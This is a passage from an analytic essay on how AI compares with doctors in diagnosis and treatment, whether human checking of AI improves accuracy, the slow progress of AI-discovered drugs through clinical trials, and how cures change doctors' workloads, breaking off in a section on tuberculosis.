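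Of the five tasks, the evidence is strongest for diagnosis from written information, where several LLMs have beaten generalist doctors by wide margins. It is thinner for chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the insulin trial among the studies the authors cite, but that assistant followed dosing rules that clinicians had entered, so the trial supports automating a rule more than trusting an LLM's judgment. For treatment, the authors' standard is agreement with guidelines, which doesn't measure whether a plan suits the patient.

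There is also a gap between the first two steps, because "rivals or outperforms" includes cases where AI only matches doctors, while the claim about human checking applies only where AI is consistently better. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that doctors did as well as AI or better in a few recent studies, for example with an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and with cases that had unusual features.

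Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare companies in its portfolio. The *JAMA* article is an opinion piece, although the journal's press release called it a peer-reviewed study. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the authors also selected and interpreted the studies it rests on, which is a reason to treat their summary with caution. The American Medical Association (AMA), which leads the opposition, represents doctors whose incomes are at stake.

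### When checking helps

The claim about human checking rests mainly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than AI, but worse than AI alone when AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics.

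Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A doctor checks every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share w of the right ones. Then:

accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Take a doctor who corrects 30% of the AI's errors and overturns 10% of its right answers. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the pair reaches 66%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same doctor lowers the accuracy to 78%, because there are now fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In general, checking improves accuracy only if

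c / w > a / (1 − a)

When an AI is 90% accurate, a doctor's check improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of spoiling right ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the multiple has to be more than 999. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time would mostly introduce mistakes.

Experiments suggest that doctors aren't very good at telling right AI advice from wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. When the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of six cases, the average was 73.3%. In an American study of 457 clinicians,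 systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used barely helped. Doctors can also wrongly reject AI advice. About three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

The meta-analysis still doesn't fully support the argument in *JAMA*. Its experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved LLMs. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while the pairs tended to gain in tasks where people created something, such as a text. A doctor's work includes both. On average the pairs also did better than people alone, so a clinic that can't legally use AI without a doctor still has a reason to give it to its doctors.

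The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In 100 cases with the AI that is right 80% of the time, the doctor corrects six errors and introduces eight. If the six were missed heart attacks and the eight are unnecessary blood tests, the patients are better off. The values of c and w also depend on how a hospital organises the checking. A doctor who reviews only the cases in which the AI is uncertain has fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. A doctor who examines the patient may also correct errors that nobody could find from the text the AI read. Njeri's patient, for example, needed both the program that flagged his heart rate and an examination with a stethoscope.

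In a well-known early trial on diagnosis by Goh and colleagues in 2024, access to GPT-4 barely raised doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did far better than they did. This fits the *JAMA* argument, but the doctors were solving cases and could consult GPT-4 as they wished, rather than checking a finished answer. The results might have been better if the AI had answered first and the doctors had objected only with a stated reason.

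Later results vary. In the same group's trial on management, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Doctors did somewhat worse than the AI at Cedars-Sinai, but in the NOHARM study they had something to add to the AI's plans. These results suggest that casual checking by doctors adds little to a strong AI system and sometimes makes its results worse, but they don't rule out that other forms of checking could help.

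### Ranji's reply: process and outcome

The best objection to the *JAMA* article comes from Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He starts from a standard way of judging medical care by structure (what a clinic has, such as staff and equipment), process (what the staff do) and outcome (what happens to the patient). Hospitals spent decades improving processes because they were easy to measure, and often learned that patients were no better off. Studies of AI also mostly measure processes, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the process improved but the outcome did not.

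His general point is right, and the Nigerian study strengthens it, because even the improvement in process mostly disappeared when the grader had seen the patient. But the Kenyan trial is poor evidence against AI working alone, since every patient saw a clinical officer. Emanuel could cite the trial for his own side, because the AI's advice was nearly always sound and the panel thought the officers usually responded to it badly. The health workers in the Nigerian study were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the advice that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. But the AI's advice on tests and prescriptions there was about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it, so removing the human would not have helped.

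Both African studies also tested old technology. The Kenyan tool used GPT-4o, and reasoning models have since done much better on written cases. IT之家 reports that Emanuel responded to sceptics by saying the article is a forecast for four years ahead. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but a better model would not resolve the problems of the untested patients and the 14-day limit.

Requiring proof from patient outcomes can also be too strict. Doctors have never had to show in a trial that their ordinary visits reduce deaths, and a standard that requires 139,000 patients would block almost any change to primary care. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing conditions in which outcomes are common and appear quickly. For example, they would need only about 400 patients in each group to confirm that AI raises the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 50% to 60%. They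 could compare a doctor, a doctor with AI, and AI alone with a doctor on call. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and told Southwick that a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding it back.

### The AMA and Wachter

The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published their own framework in the same week as the article. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they accept that individual tasks will change but hold that a doctor's lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and overseeing the technology, will not. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks".

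The strongest version of this argument is that a doctor's tasks form a strong bundle. Five studies showing that AI beats doctors at five different tasks wouldn't show that it can combine them in the care of one patient. The AMIE study of disease management, which covered three successive visits, is some evidence that it can, although the patients were actors. Whyte also asks whether people would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room for chest pain. This argument is weaker, because the answer should depend on which option is more likely to keep them alive.

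Andrew Parsons and his co-author Adam Rodman defend the doctor's role on different grounds. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes, because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. Accuracy studies can't refute this argument. But accountability does little to protect patients if the doctor can't detect the AI's errors. According to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Mello asks whether it is fair to blame a doctor who trusted an AI system that had been right the last 20 times. States can also make a company that sells an AI system pay for the system's mistakes, as Utah now does.

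Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book on AI in medicine, expects AI-aided doctors to provide the top tier of care and AI alone to provide the "economy class". He concedes more than the AMA does, agreeing that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management once somebody has assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. He also expects AI to learn to assemble the facts from messy real cases. He disagrees with Emanuel about what else doctors contribute. He compares them to hotel doormen, whose other work a hotel notices only after replacing them with automatic doors.

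Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Their argument holds if AI would make fewer such errors with the same patients, but nobody has yet shown this in real clinics. Wachter likewise can't point to a trial in which the doctor's other contributions improved health. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, hopes that AI will free doctors from the screen and give them more time for patients. The radiologists' experience suggests that hospitals may fill that time with more cases.

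Wachter could also be right about what patients prefer even if he is wrong about accuracy. Many people might pay for a doctor who knows them, even if the AI decides better without the doctor's corrections. A clinic could offer both by letting the AI choose the drug while a doctor or nurse examines the patient, explains the choice and finds out whether the patient will take it. This hybrid care would differ from the kind criticised in *JAMA* because nobody would overrule the AI on the tasks it does better.

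### Loss of skill

Doctors who use AI routinely may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out such growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

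The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI. A fall of six points within months would be a large loss of skill for experienced doctors, and other researchers should try to reproduce the result.

If the effect is real, it supports the *JAMA* forecast, because it would widen the gap between AI and unaided doctors and make doctors worse at catching the AI's mistakes. But it would also be a serious problem for the plan to rely on AI alone. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. Under that plan, those doctors would have had even less practice than the ones in Poland.

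AI doesn't have to have this effect. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians were apparently learning to avoid the mistakes, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. The order of work may explain the difference. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it, whereas AI Consult responds after the clinician writes something down. Hospitals that want to preserve their doctors' skills could have them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

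## Finding cures: what AI speeds up and what still takes years

Practising doctors mostly don't look for cures. The doctor who treats the woman with type 2 diabetes chooses among existing drugs, while biologists, chemists and drug companies develop new ones. Some doctors do research or enrol their patients in trials, but that is separate work from seeing patients. AI has made the laboratory part of the search much faster, but it has helped far less with the trials in people, which take longer and which most drugs fail.

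### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers choose the target, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Three phases of trials in people follow, and the company then asks a regulator for permission to sell the drug. The whole path can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The trial sizes and lengths in the table come from *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research.

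| Step | What happens | What AI does | What AI can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers look for a protein or gene that drives the disease | Searches genetic data and published papers for candidates | Finding out whether acting on the target helps people |
| Molecule | Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target | Designs compounds and predicts how they will bind | Making the compound and testing it |
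| Cells and animals | Researchers look for toxic effects and estimate a safe dose | Flags some compounds that are likely to be toxic | The weeks or months in which harm may appear |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug for several months, to test safety and dose | Helps plan the doses | Raising the dose in steps and watching for harm |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it for several months to two years, to look for benefit and side effects | Helps choose patients who are likely to respond | Enrolling patients and waiting for the disease to change |
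| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years, to confirm the benefit | Checks data and drafts reports | Enrolment, waiting, and detecting rare harms |
| Approval | The regulator examines the evidence | Drafts parts of the application | Getting the regulator's experts to agree |

AI saves the most time in finding a molecule to test. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a molecule ready for formal testing, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. By the company's own count, that saves 17 to 35 months. If the whole process takes 15 years, saving even 35 months makes it only about 1.24 times as fast, because the other steps take as long as before. The same limit applies when a doctor hands over part of a visit to AI.

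To enrol patients, each hospital in a trial has to sign a contract, train its staff and find suitable patients who agree to take part. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with "the big stuff" of running trials at hundreds or thousands of sites, as he told *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). The industry's figures fit his view so far. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that overall development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because of slow enrolment.

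Detecting rare harms takes large numbers of patients. If a drug destroys the liver of one person in 10,000, a phase 3 trial that gives it to 1,500 people has only a 14% chance of seeing a case. A model that could predict the damage from the molecule's structure would help a great deal, but a regulator would want to see many predictions come true before accepting them in place of evidence from patients.

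### Six or seven in a hundred

Most drugs that enter trials never reach a pharmacy. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3. Multiplying the three rates gives the share that gets through:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 = 5.8%

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 = 6.9%

The same sum shows where an improvement would matter most.

| Assumption | Drugs that get through, per 100 entering phase 1 |
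|---|---|
| The FDA's rates | 5.8 to 6.9 |
| Phase 1 never fails | 8.3 to 9.9 |
| The phase 2 rate doubles to 66% | 11.6 to 13.9 |
| Both | 16.5 to 19.8 |

Predicting safety perfectly in phase 1 would add about three approved drugs for every hundred that enter trials, because most drugs already pass that phase. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the number approved.

The FDA's percentages are rough, and its figure for phase 3 is lower than most. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), a spokesperson for the AI drug company Recursion puts the industry's failure rate at 90%, which would mean about ten drugs in a hundred succeed. A higher success rate for phase 3 would raise every row of the table in the same proportion, so improving phase 2 would still help more.

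### How AI-discovered molecules have done

The best-known study of AI drugs in trials, by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group and elsewhere, appeared in 2024. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the study's percentages: 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 (88%), and 4 of 10 in phase 2 (40%). The phase 1 rate looks spectacular against the historical rate of 40% to 65% that commentators usually cite, but only good against the FDA's 70%. With only 24 drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97%. For phase 2 the range is 12% to 74%, which is too wide to be of much use.

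The definition of an AI-discovered drug was also loose. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label whether AI assisted with one step or drove the whole project, and that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

Roland's analysis of May 2026 is newer and uses a stricter definition, counting only programmes in which the researchers had verified that AI was involved. It compares them with other programmes at small drug companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished phase 3 to analyse. The sample is again small. Success rates for the industry as a whole haven't changed.

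If 75% of drugs passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, 6.2 to 7.4 of every hundred would succeed based on the FDA's figures, about half a drug more than before. The gain would be larger if the comparable companies' starting pass rate was well below 70%, as Roland's wording implies. ProMarket reports that the Boston Consulting Group estimated the overall effect to be positive but modest.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule, how long it lasts and whether it is toxic. AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease, and even a well-designed molecule fails if the target is wrong.

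Even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect an easier choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, by Bender and colleagues, argues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Roland also found that AI had most often designed a molecule for a known target and less often found the target.

### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

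Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug in which AI did both. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually replaces healthy lung for no known reason. About five million people have the disease, and they live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial.

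Insilico's AI systems first picked out TNIK, a protein that helps activate the cells that make scar tissue. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked it to fibrosis before. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that once the researchers knew the shape of the relevant part of the protein, the software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds at one point and fill a deep pocket nearby.

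The phase 2a trial included 71 adults at 21 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and participants could stay on their usual drugs. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Average capacity rose by 98.4 mL with the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL with the placebo. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

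Any gain is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

The phase 3 trial began in September 2026. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, and its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Each patient needs only one year of treatment, so about two of the three years will go on recruiting patients and analysing the results, which is longer than Insilico says it takes to design the average molecule.

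Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, or AI that creates new designs. Generate Biomedicines may dispute this, because it gave its asthma antibody GB-0895 to the first patient in a phase 3 trial in January and says it used AI to optimise the antibody.

### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Zasocitinib, a pill that blocks a protein called TYK2, is further along. It is for psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches on the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda for at least $4 billion.

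In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda also tested it against Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that more than a third of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, over twice the share with Sotyktu. Takeda hadn't published the detailed data when that article came out. The FDA is reviewing the drug and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

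To find zasocitinib, Nimbus researchers assessed more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, has said he wouldn't call a molecule found in 2020 the first AI drug, though many headlines will if the FDA approves it. He is right to be careful, because chemists have used physics simulations for decades and Nimbus already knew that TYK2 was a promising target. The result is good evidence that computers can help find a better molecule, but not that they can identify the cause of a disease.

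GB-0895 is limited as evidence in the same way, because an approved asthma drug already blocks its target. Of the three candidates, only rentosertib tests whether AI can choose a new target.

### No approvals yet, and several failures

AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on November 18, 2026, shows no regulatory approval for zasocitinib or rentosertib and lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reached the same conclusion a month earlier. The nearest thing to an exception is baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill that the company BenevolentAI used AI to identify in early 2020 as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Large trials later showed that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. Doctors already knew its side effects, so it could skip much of the usual development process.

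Other AI drugs have failed or stalled. *AI in Drug Discovery*, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, Bilodeau and IntuitionLabs describe these cases:

| Candidate | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The developers stopped after phase 1, although it seemed safe |
| BenevolentAI's lead drug | Eczema | It didn't work well enough, and the company cut 30% of its staff |
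| Exscientia's A2A programme | Cancer | The company stopped after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs do little |
| Recursion's REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | It showed limited benefit |
| Verge's VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | It never got past an early trial |
| Schrödinger's SGR-2921 | A blood cancer | The company stopped in August 2025 after two deaths related to treatment |

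Most of these drugs were dropped because they did too little, or because their makers expected them to, rather than because they were poisonous. Drugs from conventional laboratories usually fail for the same reason. These failures don't show that AI is useless, because at ordinary success rates more than 90 of every 100 candidates would fail even if AI had designed them all well.

### Control and cure

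Neither of the leading drugs is meant as a cure. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial measures how quickly patients' lungs decline, and psoriasis usually returns when patients stop treatment. The approved drugs for lung fibrosis only slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. If rentosertib restores some lung capacity, it will be better than these drugs, but patients will probably have to keep taking it.

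Sickle cell disease shows what a cure involves. A one-letter change in a gene makes red blood cells stiff and curved, so they block small vessels and cause severe pain. In 1948 the New York paediatrician Janet Watson suggested that newborns with the disease seem well because they still have the foetal form of haemoglobin. Sixty years later, geneticists identified BCL11A, the gene that switches the foetal form off after birth. In the treatment Casgevy, doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and technicians use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the part of BCL11A that keeps it active in developing red blood cells. Doctors then clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells.

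The FDA approved Casgevy in December 2023. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients researchers had followed long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Since the stem cells keep dividing, one treatment may last for life, though researchers plan to follow patients for 15 years to check. It costs about $2.2 million in the United States. The treatment came from a doctor's observation, decades of genetics and a tool that researchers adapted from the immune system of bacteria, and AI had no notable part in its development.

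In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor made for him alone. He had a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with this form die in early infancy. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru took six months to build and test an editor that would correct the faulty letter in his gene. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed half as much medicine. This isn't yet a cure by the definition used here, because he still needed some treatment. Again, AI wasn't central, since the team found its editor by testing candidates in cells.

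Treatments can sometimes skip the three phases of trials. The FDA allowed KJ's within about a week because the baby was likely to die or suffer brain damage and nobody else had the same mutation. Ahrens-Nicklas also treats children with such diseases, so some researchers are practising doctors too.

AI may contribute more to the next treatments of this kind. The company Profluent reported in 2024 that gene editors designed by its AI models worked in human cells. But both diseases are each caused by a fault in a single known gene, so researchers knew what to change. The woman with type 2 diabetes has no such fault. Her weight, age and habits all raise her risk, as do hundreds of genetic variants that each have a slight effect, so no single edit would end the disease.

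Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour, then make a personal treatment that trains the immune system to attack them. People worked out the method, but AI contributes to treating each patient. In September 2026 the companies announced that a phase 3 trial in melanoma had met its goals of keeping the cancer from returning or spreading after surgery. A patient whose cancer never returns has in effect been cured.

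### What Hassabis and Amodei expect

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". His main reason was AlphaFold. Working out one protein's shape could take a doctoral student years, and AlphaFold predicted more than 200 million. He thinks AI could likewise cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks.

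In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period would begin only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to run research projects by itself. He thinks this progress could end most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most genetic diseases.

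He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and gene sequencing, that people could often have made years earlier. Many more talented researchers should therefore make many more of these discoveries, and AI could supply millions of such researchers. Because cells grow and trials run at their own speed, he expects progress to be about ten times faster, not a hundred. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to see any effect. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well and became available within a year.

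The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In Takeda's zasocitinib trials, around 70% of patients did well on the drug, compared with 12% on the placebo. A standard formula suggests that about ten patients in each group would have been enough to show that difference. The trials had to be far larger mainly to find out about side effects, and a stronger benefit doesn't make rare harms appear sooner.

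The Covid-19 vaccines are a less useful precedent. Their trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and produced results in about four months because the virus was so widespread that enough people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. Governments also paid for factories before the results came in. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers may have to wait years for healthy people to develop symptoms, however well the drug works. AI could shorten that wait if it found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the disease, as HbA1c does for damage from diabetes. Researchers would still need long trials to prove that the sign was reliable.

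### What drug developers object to

Many people who develop drugs think the forecasts concentrate on the wrong part of the problem. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, argued in October 2026 that AI will produce more drug candidates than the rest of the system can absorb. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase 2 trials to a toll booth with one slow lane, where a faster car reaches the queue sooner but doesn't get through it any faster.

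Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development doubled while American approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio makes its money from running trials faster, so it has an interest in saying that trials are the bottleneck, but the approval figures are public. At around 50 approvals a year, a decade would bring about 500 new drugs, most of them to control diseases rather than cure them, and there are several thousand rare genetic diseases alone.

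Jack Scannell, who has studied the drug industry's productivity as an analyst, notes in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that researchers became vastly more efficient at sequencing DNA, working out protein structures and designing drugs by computer, while drug research as a whole produced less for the money. He and his colleagues had named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. AlphaFold is a huge advance in working out protein structures, a task that had already become more efficient without improving the industry's overall productivity much.

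Ray Dogum, a trade publication editor, writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that he is "highly doubtful" AI will cure most diseases within ten years. He isn't hostile to the technology, and notes that Isomorphic alone raised $5 billion this year. Investors evidently expect valuable drugs, but a company can be worth a lot without eliminating any disease.

Hassabis's decade leaves little room for delay. If a project starts in January 2027 and AI delivers a molecule in 13 months, a year of animal tests, six months of phase 1, a year of phase 2 and three years of phase 3 would take it to roughly the middle of 2033. With about a year for the regulator, patients could have the drug in 2034. This timetable assumes no gaps between the stages and success at the first attempt, which happens less than one time in ten. A few important cures by 2035 are quite possible, but curing all disease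 would require nearly every project to succeed at its first attempt and thousands of trials to recruit patients at the same time.

### Could better models of biology change the odds?

The best reply to the drug developers is that AI might improve phase 2 itself. So far, AI has mostly designed molecules for targets that people chose. A system that could predict what happens in a patient's body when a drug blocks a protein would let companies drop the wrong targets before working on them for years. Mice and cells in a dish are often misleading models of patients. Scannell himself sees this gap between laboratory models and people as a major cause of the industry's poor productivity, which gives the reply some support.

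There is also evidence that choosing better targets works. In *Nature* in 2024, Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. The difference came from knowing more about human genetics, not from running trials differently. If AI could provide evidence of similar quality for targets where the genetics is unclear, doubling the phase 2 success rate would be a realistic goal. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by an investor in early-stage companies, agrees that trials are the main reason drugs cost more and more, but still expects AI to produce better medicines.

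AI models can't yet reliably predict how human tissue responds to drugs, mostly for lack of data. AlphaFold learned from a public collection of well over 100,000 experimentally determined protein structures, but no comparable collection exists for drug responses in human tissue. Daphne Koller, a machine-learning pioneer who founded the drug company insitro, thinks the field needs a thousand times more data, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026). In a 2025 test described in Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma*, simple linear formulas predicted how cells respond to a gene change as well as five large AI models did. Newer models may do better, but predicting how a cell responds in a dish is still far from predicting how a patient will. The head of Nimbus, the company that found zasocitinib, warns in LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery*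 that better models don't automatically lead to better medicines.

Robert Nelsen, another biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once there is enough data on cells and populations. That may well be true, but somebody has to collect the data first, and some of it can come only from watching patients for years. A much more capable AI could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer. Amodei and the drug developers disagree mainly about how many fewer, and neither side has measured it.

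Researchers could settle the narrower question of phase 2 success fairly soon, but they would have to separate drugs whose targets AI chose from those for which it only designed the molecule. By the usual sample-size formula, they would need about 32 drugs with AI-chosen targets and 32 others to confirm that the success rate had doubled from 33% to 66%. The 2024 analysis had phase 2 results for ten AI drugs in total, counting all kinds together.

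## When a disease becomes curable: what happened to its doctors

A new cure won't necessarily leave the doctors who now treat the disease with less work. Antibiotics emptied the tuberculosis hospitals within about 25 years. The pills that cure hepatitis C first brought a rush of patients to liver specialists, but those specialists now write only a minority of the prescriptions. People with HIV who would otherwise have died young now need decades of care, because the drugs keep them alive without curing them. A simple model of doctors' hours explains much of the difference between these outcomes.

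### A model of the workload

Suppose that a disease has I new cases a year (its incidence), that patients live with it for D years, and that each patient takes up h hours of a doctor's time a year. If these numbers stay the same for long enough, I × D people have the disease at any time (its prevalence), and

yearly work under control = I × D × h

With 1,000 new cases a year, 20 years of illness and 2 hours a year, there are 20,000 patients, who need 40,000 hours. Now suppose that somebody finds a cure that takes c hours per patient. Once doctors have cured everyone who already had the disease, only the new cases are left:

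yearly work under a cure = I × c

If c is 10 hours, that comes to 10,000 hours a year, a quarter of the old workload.

But the 20,000 existing patients want the cure too. Treating them takes 200,000 hours, or 40,000 a year if doctors do it in five years. New cases bring the total to 50,000 hours a year, already more than before, and patients who are still waiting also need their usual care. The table assumes that doctors cure new patients at once and work through the existing ones at a steady pace, and that no one dies while waiting.

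| Year | Curing new cases | Curing existing patients | Care for those still waiting | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cure | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 36,000 | 86,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 78,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 62,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| 6 onwards | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

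The work more than doubles in the first year and drops by 80% after the fifth year. A country that trained new specialists for the peak would have far too many by the time they qualified. Clearing the backlog over 20 years would lower the first year's total to 59,000 hours, but some patients would wait 20 years for a cure.

In the long run, a cure saves work only if it takes fewer hours per patient (c) than caring for the patient for as long as the disease would otherwise last (D × h), which is 40 hours here. Any check-ups after the cure count towards c. A treatment that keeps patients alive without curing them adds work because they have the disease for longer, which raises D. In an infectious disease, cures can also reduce the number of new cases (I), because cured people no longer infect others, though they may catch the disease again.

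### Tuberculosis: from sanatorium to chest clinic

Before antibiotics, tuberculosis patients spent months in sanatoriums, where doctors prescribed rest and sometimes collapsed a diseased lung so that it could heal. Deaths from the disease in the United States were already falling before the first effective drugs were in general use, from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 40 in 1945.

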